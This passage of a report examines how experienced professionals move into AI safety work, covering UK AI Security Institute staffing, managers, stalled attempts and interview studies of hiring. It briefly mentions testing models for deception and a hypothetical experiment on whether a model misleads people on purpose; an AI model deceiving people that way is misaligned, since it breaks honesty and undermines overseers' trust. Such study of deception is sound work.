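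Experience of public spending was probably useful too, since senior officials regularly justify purchases to the Treasury and few machine-learning researchers have ever had to. The taskforce arranged computing power through the prime minister's data science team and helped the department and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of AI chips. Its reports do not record who did which part of this work.

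Ministers' trust in the institute is hard to measure, but events in November 2026 give some idea of it. The institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the institute later published their letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were "highly uncertain" but thought AI's abilities might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and they saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

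At the same hearing Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, so the letter may not have been decisive. But he was willing to repeat its warning in public and to let others read the letter. One of its two signatories was a career official who had moved into AI only three years earlier.

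### Has the staffing worked?

The taskforce's own measure, years of experience, shows that it could attract researchers but doesn't show what they achieved in government. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung reported in November 2024 that the institute had tested 16 models and released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. They said other governments and some leading developers had adopted Inspect, which suggests that it was good.

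Two months later TIME, a more independent source, concluded that the institute had won the AI industry's respect and hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but had not proved that its tests made AI systems safer. The institute often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them. Some evidence has since come from Xander Davies, who leads a team that attacks models to find their weaknesses. He is in a position to know, though he is describing his own team's success. He said in the New York Times profile that companies try to fix the problems his team reports and then tell the institute what they did.

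The institute cannot compel anyone to take part. Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that the government planned to give it a basis in law, but in October 2026 its access still depended on voluntary agreements. Its record cannot be credited entirely to its mix of officials and researchers, because it has also had a lot of money. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, roughly nine times the $10 million for its US counterpart. In October, the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

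### From government to a nonprofit

Government experience can also lead to a job outside the state. Joping Chai manages staff and operations at Apollo Research, a London nonprofit that tests models for deception and became one of the taskforce's partners in 2023. Chai came from outside the AI safety community, having worked at the consultancy BCG X, the online retailer Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division, which oversees personnel policy for the country's civil service. The source, a short biography for BlueDot Impact's panel discussion *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, does not show which of the three jobs mattered most to Apollo, so Chai's business experience may have helped as much as the government experience.

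Some people in the field doubt that former officials can adapt. A public-health official with over 20 years' experience, mostly in US federal, state and local government, wrote on an online forum that several people had told her former government employees were a poor fit for AI safety because they were too rigid and rule-bound. She had heard this in general conversations and about particular projects, but never about a specific job.

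She accepted that this might be true of some government workplaces, but said it was wrong about public health. Her colleagues often had to decide what to do about completely new problems without enough information or money. She also complained that many AI safety jobs favour people from start-ups, although the same skills can be learned elsewhere.

The British institute's history supports her. Hogarth, an investor who knew start-ups well, gave civil servants much of the credit for the taskforce's speed. Ilott and Burnikell had both worked on the pandemic, when the government had to act before the science was clear. The taskforce needed people who could work quickly, though, so its officials are unlikely to be typical. Some officials would probably struggle in a nonprofit of ten people with few written procedures, but an employer who rejected all of them for that reason would have turned down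 Ilott.

This prejudice could do more harm in the United States, where federal job cuts in 2025 put many experienced officials on the job market. A British official can transfer to the institute and later go back, as Beaumont did, but an American who has lost a federal job has to persuade a new employer. The most obvious one, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lacks the budget to hire many people. Most former officials would have to apply to nonprofits and companies, where they may meet the same prejudice.

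## Managers: a school principal who became an AI safety adviser

A manager's skills transfer between countries more easily than a lawyer's or a civil servant's, but they are harder to show to a new employer. Most of a good manager's work is visible only inside the old organisation, whereas a researcher can send a paper. Moneer, a former school principal, dealt with this by spending about a year on courses, conferences and unpaid work before he found a full-time job in AI safety. Other managers have moved straight from business into senior posts.

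### From Abu Dhabi to Successif

Moneer ran Ittihad National Private School in Abu Dhabi from 2012 to 2022. He then worked as a freelance consultant until 2024, and for part of that time also did evaluation work at Renaisi in London. A master's degree in social business had persuaded him that some projects do up to 100 times as much good as others with the same money. After reading about AI, he decided to look for work on its risks and took a self-funded sabbatical to do so.

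Moneer kept a log of his search, and in *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* he reports more than 170 actions in a year, about three a week. Roughly 40% went on job applications and work tests (sample tasks that employers set), and he divided the rest evenly between study, meeting people and small projects. If those shares refer to actions rather than hours, he completed nearly 70 applications and work tests.

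Eight of the steps he describes were work for other people, apparently all unpaid. Two of them were reviews of a "theory of change", an organisation's account of how its activities are meant to produce the result it wants.

| Date | Work | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Reviewed High Impact Medicine's theory of change | A seat on its advisory board |
| October 2024 | Reviewed Effective Altruism Germany's theory of change | None reported |
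| October 2024 | Trained High Impact Medicine's core team to run better meetings | None reported |
| November 2024 | Worked on a recruitment link between his old university and the charity incubator Ambitious Impact | None reported |
| November 2024 | Began coaching the director of an AI safety organisation every week | A seat on its advisory board, and confidence for his final job interview |
| December 2024 | Proposed better ways for BlueDot Impact to monitor the quality of its course facilitators | Doubled as a course project |
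| January 2025 | Tested an introduction to machine learning as a non-technical reader | None reported |
| February 2025 | Facilitated a six-week programme for experienced professionals changing career | Pointed him to jobs in talent development |

Moneer got the job through a meet-up that had nothing to do with AI. In September 2024, at an effective altruism conference in Berlin, he and three coaches hosted a meet-up on conflict and difficult conversations. It grew out of his interest in nonviolent communication, a method of handling conflict. He had also given a short talk on the method at a consultants' retreat that April, and he counts the talk among his first small tests of how people in the field would respond to his ideas. One of the coaches at the meet-up, Simon Haberfellner, later became his career adviser at Successif, which helps experienced professionals move into work on AI risk.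 Haberfellner referred him for a job there, and Moneer accepted it in July 2025.

The unpaid work may still have mattered. A referral gets a candidate considered, and the coaching gave Moneer something recent and relevant to talk about in the interview. He cannot know whether Successif would have hired him without it. After a reader asked about a more direct route, he added a warning to his post saying that hindsight, survivorship bias and a wish to credit his own strategy had probably influenced his account.

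Moneer's search also prepared him unusually well for his new job, because Successif wanted someone to advise people who were changing careers, which he had just done. His title is adviser on AI law and policy, though his career history includes no legal post. A principal who hoped to run a research group's finances would probably gain less from a year spent the same way.

### What he already knew and what he had to learn

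Moneer used his coaching and evaluation skills almost unchanged. As a principal he had led staff and helped them improve, and he did much the same for the director he coached. For BlueDot he interviewed participants and facilitators, and applied the methods schools use to check teaching quality. He had learned the meeting technique he taught outside his profession, in an unpaid role on the board of his daughter's forest school.

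Almost everything he had to learn was background knowledge. By late 2024 he had been to at least six conferences and events, read more than 100 articles and held more than 100 one-to-one conversations with people in organisations working on several problems. He took an introductory course on AI alignment and then BlueDot's courses on alignment and governance. For the governance course, he wrote about agreements that benefit all sides, drawing on earlier peace work in Israel and Palestine. He did not become a programmer, and he was qualified for the machine-learning introduction because he did not know the subject.

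He also had to find out which job he wanted. In late 2024 he was considering operations or personnel work, and he did not think of advising until he facilitated the programme for career-changers.

Moneer put all this on his CV under the heading of a career transition, listing his courses and the number of conversations, projects and events. He regards it as a substitute for formal experience in the field. It is weaker evidence than a job, since 100 conversations can teach a person a lot or very little, but it shows persistence. Some people interviewed in 2026 about experienced newcomers thought a competent senior professional could gain a working knowledge of the field in weeks. If they are right, Moneer spent much of his year finding an employer rather than learning the field.

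### Managers hired from business

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy, appointed Phil Lau vice president of operations in June 2026 to oversee its operations and programme teams. He had been chief operating officer of a digital design agency, where he was responsible for profit and loss, and before that head of operations for a Google research and development group working on sustainability and workplaces. According to the announcement (Center for AI Safety, 2026), he has spent nearly two decades helping organisations grow; it mentions no earlier work on AI safety. The Center published the announcement as he arrived, so it covers what his employer hopes he will do and gives no results.

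Apollo Research hired its chief operating officer, Chris Akin, after 15 years in operations and commercial work, including launching consumer brands in East Africa. He runs legal affairs, finance, hiring, sales and corporate governance. In Foresight Institute's *Chris Akin*, he describes his job as building what researchers need to do their best work. Yordanos Asmare heads people operations at FAR.AI, an American research group. According to BlueDot Impact, she had spent more than ten years in recruitment and operations for venture capital, start-ups and charities, and has a degree in English literature.

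Short biographies like these may leave out a year of courses and conferences. But the posts also differ from the one Moneer found, because employment contracts and accounts need much the same care in any organisation. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, 80,000 Hours' guide to senior management jobs, advises that candidates usually need less knowledge of AI safety when the employer defines the post more narrowly, such as building personnel or IT systems.

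Employers rarely publish what a manager changed. The closest example is the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announces that Brigit Goebelbecker will move from the UK AI Security Institute to lead the foundation from October 2026. She had spent two years working with the institute's executives on strategy as it grew, by the foundation's count, from dozens of staff to hundreds. The foundation credits her with a central part in setting the institute's priorities and ensuring it had the structure to carry them out. The claim is specific, but it comes from her next employer in an announcement meant to welcome her, and several other people were running the institute at the time.

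### What a manager adds to a group of researchers

Many AI safety organisations began with a few researchers who could settle most questions by talking to each other. This gets harder as they grow. 80,000 Hours knows of one nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. Someone has to decide how to set salaries, what to look for in applicants and who may approve what. If nobody else does, the founder has to, which leaves less time for research. One chief of staff told 80,000 Hours that their most useful work had been running a hiring round and drafting public statements, because this freed the chief executive for more urgent decisions.

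At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, Nate Soares handed the top job to Malo Bourgon. Soares said the change mostly formalised how things already worked, since Bourgon had run the institute day to day for many years. During the pandemic, Bourgon had also found and managed a rural residence for staff who wanted to leave the cities. He had earned trust by working inside the institute, which a new hire from outside has not had the chance to do.

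Managers from other fields may also find that some of their habits no longer fit. A cautious finance director would normally build up reserves for lean years, but an organisation that expects the most important decisions about AI to be made within the next few years might want to spend the money now. The director has to understand that forecast well enough to argue with it. One leader told 80,000 Hours that it would be worth hiring a candidate with several years' less management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on such questions. Many organisations therefore promote junior staff who already share their way of thinking.

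Managers can help with the research too. Cameron Holmes spent ten years in London as a technical product manager, building data and analytics products for financial firms, and finished as a director of product management, according to his forum profile, *Cameron Holmes*. In January 2025 he became a research manager at MATS, the programme where Souly mentors newcomers, called scholars. A mentor typically meets a scholar for half an hour a week and talks only about the research. The research manager helps with nearly everything else, including plans, deadlines, job applications and morale.

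In *About my Job*, Holmes writes that if a research manager gives a scholar plenty of support early in a project but too little criticism, the scholar may go on to run uninformative experiments. Suppose a scholar wants to know whether a model misleads people on purpose, and plans to count its false statements. A model that does not know the answers will also make false statements, so a high count would not show intent. A manager who only encourages the scholar may not discover this until the results come in weeks later. Asking at the start what the scholar would conclude from a high or low count could save those weeks, and the manager would not need to know how to run the experiment to ask.

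An experienced manager should be used to asking this kind of question. Even so, pushing back did not come naturally to Holmes, and he had to remind himself that he would fail scholars by deferring to them. A principal who has had to tell a teacher that a lesson went badly may find pushing back easier.

### Does a research manager need research experience?

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, thinks a background in project management, people management or executive coaching can be enough for a research manager. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) reports his view that some familiarity with the research is necessary but that good research managers often don't need to be great researchers. Holmes's account of his own strengths fits this. In a game played by MATS staff, each research manager divided 15 points among the main parts of the job, and Holmes gave 6 to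 managing people, 4 to supervising research, 3 to managing projects and 2 to life coaching. When a reader asked what a candidate should check first, Holmes recommended a broad understanding of the field and an interest in keeping up with it, to see where each project fits.

The opposing argument is that general questions catch only some mistakes. The scholar who plans to count false statements might reply that the test includes only questions the model can answer. A manager without research experience may accept this and trust a weak project too much, while a researcher would ask how the scholar had checked. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on the field's hiring needs, also favours researchers for the job. It finds that the field produces plenty of young researchers but is short of senior ones who could guide them, for example as research managers.

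MATS's staffing gives this argument some support. Its research managers often have advanced degrees in technical subjects, and some of them consider research experience essential. One came to the job after 12 years at Google, but MATS also lists his doctorate in neuroscience and the independent AI safety research he had been doing since early 2024. Another, who had been a product-safety litigator and led a lobbying group, particularly enjoys helping scholars with policy and governance research, where that experience is directly relevant. The duties in MATS's job description, *Research Manager*, include giving feedback on papers and sometimes joining a research team in a supporting role.

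MATS scholars have estimated that research management helps them get 18% more done on average. A manager with six scholars would then add slightly more than one extra scholar's work (6 × 0.18 = 1.08). The true figure may be lower, because the scholars were guessing and may have favored managers who had been kind to them. The average also covers all the managers, so it doesn't show whether former researchers helped more than former product managers.

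The answer probably depends on who else checks the research. At MATS a mentor checks it every week, so a manager like Holmes can concentrate on whether the scholar has a sensible plan and is following it. Kidd's advice would be risky in an organisation where the research manager is the only senior person who reads the work. Applicants cannot tell from the job title which kind of role they are looking at. Holmes has since moved to the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, where he is again a research manager but with a significantly different balance of duties. Moneer's first offer, in June 2025, was to be a research manager at an AI governance think tank. He and the think tank decided against it because of work-life balance, so his lack of a research career was evidently not the obstacle.

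## Attempts that stalled or were given up

Moneer got a job after a year of courses and unpaid work. Many people give up before they find one, and few of them explain why. Richard Möhn, a software developer in southern Japan, explained his decision in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (rmoehn, 2020), after trying for four years to become a researcher. He had finished his bachelor's degree in 2014, so he was hardly in mid-career, but an older engineer who retrains can run into the same problems.

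### Four years of trying to become a researcher

Möhn began in April 2016 as a research student at Kagoshima University, where he experimented with interrupting AI agents that learn from rewards. He also spent much of that year applying for jobs and internships at alignment organisations. From 2017 he supported himself with part-time work. He started writing a program that he hoped would persuade one organisation to hire him. When the research nonprofit Ought turned him down, he improved some of its software anyway.

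Paul Christiano, Aaronson's former student, then paid Möhn for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, which would come to about $45,000. He wrote that this sounds like a lot to a student but not to a software developer, and he had to pay his own social insurance and save for periods without work.

He used the time to work on Christiano's ideas. In one of them, a person answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones and handing these to copies of himself, who can break them down further. Möhn wrote a program that worked roughly like this. Later he listed 23 possible research projects and chose one about a related training method, in which a model repeatedly learns to imitate a person who is helped by copies of the model. Möhn wanted to study what happens when the person makes mistakes, since each new version of the model might inherit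 them. He had to study the basics of machine learning for the third time before he ran some experiments.

Christiano did not extend the funding. Möhn applied to the EA Foundation Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and both refused, though the latter paid for Jay Bailey's studies two years later. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out research, had accepted Möhn for Toronto and picked his proposal for one of the teams. But he could not find the money to support himself during the camp, which ran from March to May.

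### Möhn's explanations

Möhn's diagram of what an independent researcher needs contains loops. Funding buys time for study and research, which lead to results and professional relationships, and a researcher needs both to get more funding. Lack of money therefore explains why he stopped when he did, but not why the funders were unconvinced.

Missing skills help explain why Möhn's attempt to move into AI alignment research stalled. He thought he knew more than most young alignment researchers about making good software, writing and working professionally, but less about mathematics, machine learning and how to do research, which seemed to matter more. His location also hurt his chances, because he lived far from the main research centres, would not move for family reasons, and knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him to work remotely. He also missed the best summer schools and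 conferences, where he might have met people who could vouch for him.

He changed his mind several times about what he had done wrong. Two weeks after publishing the post, he added that his biggest strategic mistake had probably been aiming for results and a job from the start instead of spending 2016 to 2018 studying. In December he thought projects might have been fine if he had kept to one area, perhaps programming languages, which already interested him. In the discussion under *I'm leaving AI alignment*, he said that a patient mentor with time for a weekly call would have helped him greatly in early 2016. Any of these explanations may be right, but he could not test them. A good mentor might also have told him in 2017 that he was better suited to other work.

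Another reader suggested that most people would do about as much good by working as a machine-learning engineer anywhere for a year or two before joining a safety team. Möhn agreed and could not remember why he had dismissed the idea. After leaving, he considered brushing up his machine learning for three months and then looking for such a job. But the pandemic had started and he did not want to risk his income, so he took a software job outside the field as soon as he could.

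His account leaves unclear whether the funders misjudged him. He does not give their reasons, and he insists that everyone treated him well.

Möhn's later career suggests that research was the wrong role for him. In 2020 he wrote that he would do what was fun, which meant software, operations and probably management, whereas research always left him doubting whether he was being useful. His forum profile now describes him as an operations associate at Ashgro, which handles accounting, grant management and personnel work for AI safety projects. Ashgro's advertisement for the same role offers remote work and treats knowledge of AI safety as welcome but not essential. Timing probably mattered too, because there was much less demand for a service like Ashgro's when the field was smaller.

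### Others who stopped or went back

A web developer who quit in 2017 had a similar experience, but without a grant. The developer followed a machine-learning curriculum that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, had outlined on a podcast, and checked the plan with several people, including a career adviser. After a year, the developer had no offers from safety organisations and was too burned out even to try for an ordinary machine-learning job. The developer returned to web development and now has a senior post. Bailey had more success with self-study, but he started in 2022. In 2017 the field was so small that even well-prepared applicants had few jobs to apply for.

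Søren Elverlin left what he called a comfortable software job, but did not feel competent to work directly on technical alignment and instead founded a start-up called AISafety.com. In *Retrospective* (Elverlin, 2023), he blames its failure on rapid advances in language models and the usual difficulties of start-ups. He is now project lead of a nonprofit website with the same name as the company.

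Encouragement from people in the field can make rejection harder to understand. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes job applications that went very badly, even though doctoral students and government officials called the writer "super-qualified". The writer had spent five years combining disciplines and was constantly misunderstood by colleagues with different training. Employers may have overlooked a good candidate, but people are also more generous in conversation than when choosing one applicant from hundreds.

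Some people leave because they no longer believe in the work. In *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, a software developer who began to retrain in 2022 mentions lasting uncertainty about how much one person can contribute and how far the problem is solvable. *Changing the world for the worse* is by someone who already worked in the field and left in the month that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The writer was burned out and had come to think that the money spent on AI safety had mainly sped up AI development.

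Möhn said the attempt was not all for nothing, since he had met people and learned things that would make him more useful later. Within a year he was coordinating applications for AI Safety Camp. One person who replied to him had given up on alignment around 2005 and become a software engineer in 2011. The job gave him money and confidence, and in 2017 he returned to alignment as a kind of serious hobby. He advised Möhn to stay in touch with the field, because either the field or Möhn might change.

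### Fifty rejections and then a job

In March 2025 an urban planning consultant with 30 years' experience published an account of a career change that seemed to have stalled. He had decided in 2023, at 57, to work on existential risk after talking to his son about AI. By the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, meetings and applications, and had spoken to about 140 people. Every employer he had applied to had turned him down, but in June 2025 he became operations director at MATS.

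He first applied for the wrong kind of role. He assumed that his past experience was irrelevant to such a different field, and did not seriously consider operations jobs until about April 2024. This explains only his early rejections, because most of his later applications were for senior operations posts and those failed too.

Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because he says he offered MATS the same core abilities he'd had before he started. He had since come to know the field's language and organisations, and three of his four references came from his work in it. The two directors of MATS knew, or at least knew of, every group he had recently worked with.

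It is tempting to conclude that the other employers had failed to see what he could do. But from the start of 2024 to April 2025 he made 51 applications, and three employers told him they'd had 130, 170 and 372 applicants, an average of 224. If every job had attracted that many people and the employers had drawn names from a hat, his chance of getting at least one offer would have been

1 − (223/224)^51 ≈ 0.20,

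or about one in five. He was surely a stronger candidate than a random name, but even a strong candidate could expect many rejections in such a crowded field. His account cannot show whether the employers overlooked him or simply had someone better.

Unlike Möhn, he could also wait. He still had some paid work, his family supported him, and he had no deadline for finding a job. A person with the same experience and six months' savings might have given up in late 2024, when he himself had serious doubts. One reader argued that he would do more good by staying in his old profession and donating part of his income. He admitted this could well be true, but he was somewhat burned out in that job and wanted to do something about the risk himself.

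### Emily Marais: a first offer after six months

Emily Marais, a freelance web designer and developer, was already worried about AI's effect on her trade in late 2025 when a video about AI's risks to humanity persuaded her to move into AI safety. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026), published on 9 June, describes her six months of mostly voluntary work. For AISafety.com, she ran a user research process and redesigned the events page. For IAIGA.org, she redesigned the brand and the whole website, made the site cheaper to host and set up a database of signatures. She took on commercial projects to support herself, but treated them "like a side project".

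Two careers organisations had told Marais that the field needed her skills, but she rarely saw them on job boards. People kept telling her to write publicly to show that she cared about the problem and could think clearly. She doubted that this was a good use of time for someone like an operations specialist. A hiring manager who read her post agreed, and thought applicants should instead show that they had succeeded at the kind of work they wanted to do. By June, Marais had done that twice and had some promising leads, but no contract.

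Nine days later, in *Plugging the generalist gap in AI safety with freelancers* (Marais, 2026), she reported that she had checked her email immediately after publishing the first post and found her first offer of paid work in the field, so the post cannot have produced the offer. Her later forum comments mention no further contract, so it is unclear whether the offer led to steady work.

The type of role probably explains much of the delay. A small organisation may badly need a new website without needing a full-time web designer afterwards. Marais thinks she would probably still have had no offer if she had looked for a full-time post. Location may have limited her too, since she wanted more opportunities that did not mean moving away for months. Nothing in her account suggests that she lacked skill, and six months is not long compared with the planning consultant's search.

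It is harder to say whether employers had failed to recognise her ability. At a conference in London at the end of May, a couple of people described the work they needed, heard that she did it and proposed a small trial project. They seem to have recognised her ability quickly once they met her. Her finished projects may have reassured them, but she might have had the same conversations at a conference in her first month.

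### The dispute over unpaid work

Marais had heard "whispers of exploitation" from other people trying to enter the field. They are worried about AI, have to work for free before anyone will pay them, and others expect them to make sacrifices for the cause. She did not object to any one of these, but thought the combination could lead to people being taken advantage of.

Some of her readers were more critical. One, who works in communications, argued that if organisations were desperate for generalists, applicants would not have to work unpaid for months to get a job. Another feared that the field was selecting people who could afford long periods of uncertainty over those who could contribute most, and said that one of her own career mentors was leaving because of family obligations and the need for an income. Some of the experienced professionals interviewed in 2026 also called the effort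 unsustainable. Marais wondered whether this selection was partly appropriate in a field that relies on a few donors. It might be if the jobs are insecure, but employers can warn applicants about that without asking them to work for free.

The main argument for volunteering is that people learn from it and become known. One reader, who was himself trying to enter the field, called working or volunteering with its organisations "probably the fastest way" to understand it after the basics. The planning consultant's experience gives this some support. He spent six months as the part-time, unpaid chief operating officer of a research start-up, which he put on his CV and which led to a week in the two buildings where MATS operates. But one of his references came from paid work, a contract to draw up the Centre for Effective Altruism's first operations budget. Nobody has compared how much people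 gain from paid and unpaid projects. The reader who recommended volunteering also wanted organisations to offer short assignments, such as writing a communications strategy or reviewing legal templates.

A draft of AISafety.com's *About us* page gives the organisation's funding as about $100,000 a year, which covers one full-time salary, one part-time salary and some running costs. More than 30 volunteers do much of the rest, including design and user research. The organisation does not hide its reliance on volunteers, and it could hardly have paid Marais a commercial rate. However, money is much less scarce in the field as a whole, and a funder could pay for a new website if it is worth having. The complaint about unpaid work therefore applies more to the funders than to the people running the site.

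Larger employers already pay for some trial work. The planning consultant earned $1,510 for 27 hours of work tests in early 2025, or about $56 an hour. It is odd that an applicant can be paid for a sample task when a volunteer gets nothing for a website that an organisation will use.

Marais proposes that organisations hire more freelancers for small projects, so that both sides can see whether they suit each other. An experienced grantmaker replied that this works best for jobs with a clear end and an agreed standard of quality, such as a website or a research memo. Someone inside the organisation has to define the task and explain the background, and an organisation that needs help may not have time for either. A short project doesn't justify checking a freelancer as thoroughly as a permanent employee, but if the work turns out badly, someone has to notice and have it redone. A marketing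 and communications consultant added that freelance jobs for someone with her skills were rare, and that clients sometimes fail to pay.

Applying for jobs is also unpaid work. Möhn used to spend up to a week on each application, which took a lot of time away from his research. He now spends more time hiring than applying. In a forum comment, he criticised an organisation for discussing the downsides a hiring decision would have for it without mentioning the applicants, who might put a lot of work into applying for a role that the organisation then decided not to fill.

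## How organisations judge and use experienced newcomers

Möhn has seen hiring from both sides, but most people who write publicly about it have only been applicants. In 2026 two career-changers tried to include the employers' view as well, in two linked interview studies that are probably the most detailed evidence on how AI safety organisations treat experienced newcomers.

### The two interview studies

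For the first study, the two interviewers wrote to about 20 organisations and heard back from 12. By publication, they had held seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written reply. The findings therefore come from about seven people, all senior staff who ran teams, operations, finance or hiring. Most worked in fieldbuilding and governance, and too few came from technical research groups. In the second study, which added the 25 interviews described earlier, 13 of the 18 experienced professionals called the move the most complicated career change they had made.

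Both interviewers were trying to enter the field, one from operations and the other from technology management. They already believed that generalists needed their own fellowships, and they warned readers that this might have affected what they noticed. They also adapted their questions to each person. If nine people mention a problem, the problem is real, but the number doesn't show how common it is.

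### Referrals and crowded vacancies

Personal connections were the most common way to fill generalist jobs. Four of the employers in the first study said so, and all but one of the others implied it. Typically, a manager approached someone they already knew, a departing employee recommended a successor, or two people had met at a conference.

Outside estimates also suggest that organisations fill many paid posts without an open competition. gergo (2025), in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, guessed that the share was 30 to 50%. A reader replied that it was over 80% for senior posts and about 20% for junior ones. Both estimates are only impressions. If the reader is right, an experienced applicant who relies on job boards misses more than four in five suitable posts, compared with about one in five for a graduate.

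Managers have practical reasons to prefer referrals. One organisation in the second study received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Reviewers spend 30 seconds to five minutes on each CV, so reading that many would take 6 to 56 hours. A trusted colleague's recommendation is also much harder to fake than a written application, which AI has made less informative. Some candidates now submit CVs that match the job description too exactly to be authentic, and one recruiter telephoned applicants who could not discuss the experience listed on their CVs.

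Employers disagree about how many good applicants they get. When advertising an event for generalists, BlueDot Impact claimed that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants while other vacancies often attract only a few. But a hiring manager in the second study routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance immediately. The organiser of a career bootcamp whose participants include many accomplished professionals was surprised to read about a shortage and asked to be introduced to the employers complaining of one.

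These accounts are compatible if employers mean different things by "qualified". Some want a good operations manager, and others want one who already knows the field.

### Eight months and eight stages

One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial. The applicant would have expected a less demanding process for a more senior post in another industry. Another applicant completed weeks of tests and then found that the final interviewer was not familiar with that work. In-person tests lasting several days also exclude people who need a visa or cannot take time off from their current job.

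Some organisations openly prefer an empty post to a bad hire. gergo adds that dismissing someone can worry an organisation's funders, who watch how it treats its staff. Seven of the professionals understood this caution but questioned whether it still served the field, which takes much greater risks when it awards grants. An interviewee who knew large technology companies said the best ones made an offer to the first candidate who met every requirement. Doing the same would save months, but a technology company can replace a disappointing engineer more easily than a nonprofit of ten people can replace its head of operations.

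The interviewers estimated how much time unsuccessful candidates lose to long applications. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one post, the total is 2,000 hours, and 1,996 of them bring the applicants nothing. Even if AI wrote 90% of the applications with almost no effort from the applicants, the 50 serious candidates would still have spent 200 hours, or five working weeks, on a single vacancy.

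### Which signals count

Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that in practice measured familiarity with the community. The questions covered which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had completed and whether they used the right vocabulary. One recruiter had to screen applicants for "taste" and a distinctive online presence, with no agreed definition of either. Three organisations admitted they found outside credentials hard to interpret.

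Nine candidates did not know which signals mattered. One with a decade in product management heard that building something would show initiative, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Another changed how they described their career depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about commitment or competence.

Interviewers can also be new to the work they are assessing. Eight accounts in the second study mention interviewers who were still learning how to judge operations, communications or programme management. Some of these interviewers relied heavily on AI-written questions. Five interviewees had seen job advertisements that seemed to combine all of an organisation's unmet needs into one role. Job titles can also mislead. A reader of Marais's post had seen chief of staff jobs that were strategic in some organisations and essentially administrative in others.

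Employers have good reason not to trust CVs alone. One employer found that candidates with impressive records in operations were "surprisingly underperformant" in work trials. Someone with a less obviously suitable background did better by setting priorities, working thoroughly and showing independent judgement. Employers in the first study disagreed on other points but came close to agreeing that a practical test is the best way to choose operations staff. The test has to fit the job, however. One applicant took a test of one skill for a post whose description centred on another.

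One interviewee suggested copying the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject took a single national assessment of whether they could write, analyse a problem, make recommendations and work with others. Every federal agency accepted a pass, and successful candidates had two paid years to find out whether government suited them. The AI safety field has no single employer that could impose a common test, but a few large organisations could agree to recognise each other's results. An applicant who narrowly missed one job would then not have to start again when applying for the next.

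Rejected applicants rarely find out what went wrong. Seven interviewees considered better feedback one of the field's biggest opportunities. At least one organisation has tried sending general feedback to everyone it rejected at the same stage, which takes much less time than writing to each person. Applicants also keep their criticisms to themselves. One applicant chose not to give feedback to an organisation that was also acting as a referee and was in close contact with other possible employers.

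Seven of the 18 professionals came to feel they could not sustain the effort. Five had put their energy into their own projects, including consultancies and newly registered organisations, and three more were considering it. Some of the 18 may already have found work in the field, so seven out of 18 is not a failure rate.

### The argument that newcomers lack context

Hiring managers may have a better reason for rejecting experienced people than the second study suggests. gergo, a fieldbuilder, had talked to dozens of experienced people at conferences and often heard the same story. They took an introductory course, decided to change career and applied to very selective organisations, which rejected them early and without explanation, even for posts below their level. gergo thinks many of them have the skills but either lack context or fail to show that they have it.

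The argument comes with a map that plots the skills a job needs on the vertical axis and how much context a person has on the horizontal axis. An experienced newcomer is near the top left. A young person who has spent years around the field but has never managed anyone would be near the bottom right. Employers want people near the top right, and each job requires its own combination of skills and context.

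Context here includes knowing what each organisation does and how it expects its work to reduce risk, the main threats, the important books and people, and the field's history. Candidates should also understand ideas such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. One skilled professional who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy was rejected immediately and could not understand why. After attending a conference, they told gergo that they now understood.

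Some jobs need much more context than others:

| Context matters more | Context matters less |
|---|---|
| Fieldbuilding | Operations |
| Broad policy and strategy research | Specialised subjects such as information security |
| Theoretical safety research | Experimental safety research |
| Fundraising from the field's own donors | Marketing and communications |
| Middle and senior management | |

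According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organisations can usually hire outsiders for operations work in finance and law, but tend to look inside the community for people to manage programmes or talent. A head of operations covers both kinds of work, and the appointments of Lau and Akin suggest that an outsider can nevertheless get such a broad post.

Unfamiliarity with the field can explain why a good CV fails at the first stage, but its effect is hard to separate from that of referrals. A conference that teaches a newcomer about the field also introduces them to future employers, so either could be the reason they get a job soon afterwards. By the time the planning consultant joined MATS, he had both learned the field's language and found three referees.

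Newcomers who lack context can also find it harder to gain more. A commenter with a hardware background said that lacking context had limited him mainly at the beginning, because career advisers and conferences expected applicants to know the field already. He hadn't noticed it hurting his job applications, which fits gergo's view that specialists need less context. Even so, after spending 5 to 15 hours a week on the career change for two years, he was still waiting for an offer that met his standards.

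Knowing the field's jargon is probably less important than applicants think. A hiring manager at a small governance group told gergo that candidates did not need to know the field's jargon, people or events, but did need to have thought seriously about the risks and to accept that very capable AI might arrive fairly soon. A candidate who understood that AI development could accelerate suddenly would not need to know the phrase "takeoff speed", for example. He had looked for ways to hire outsiders because he thought the field recruited too much from its own circle.

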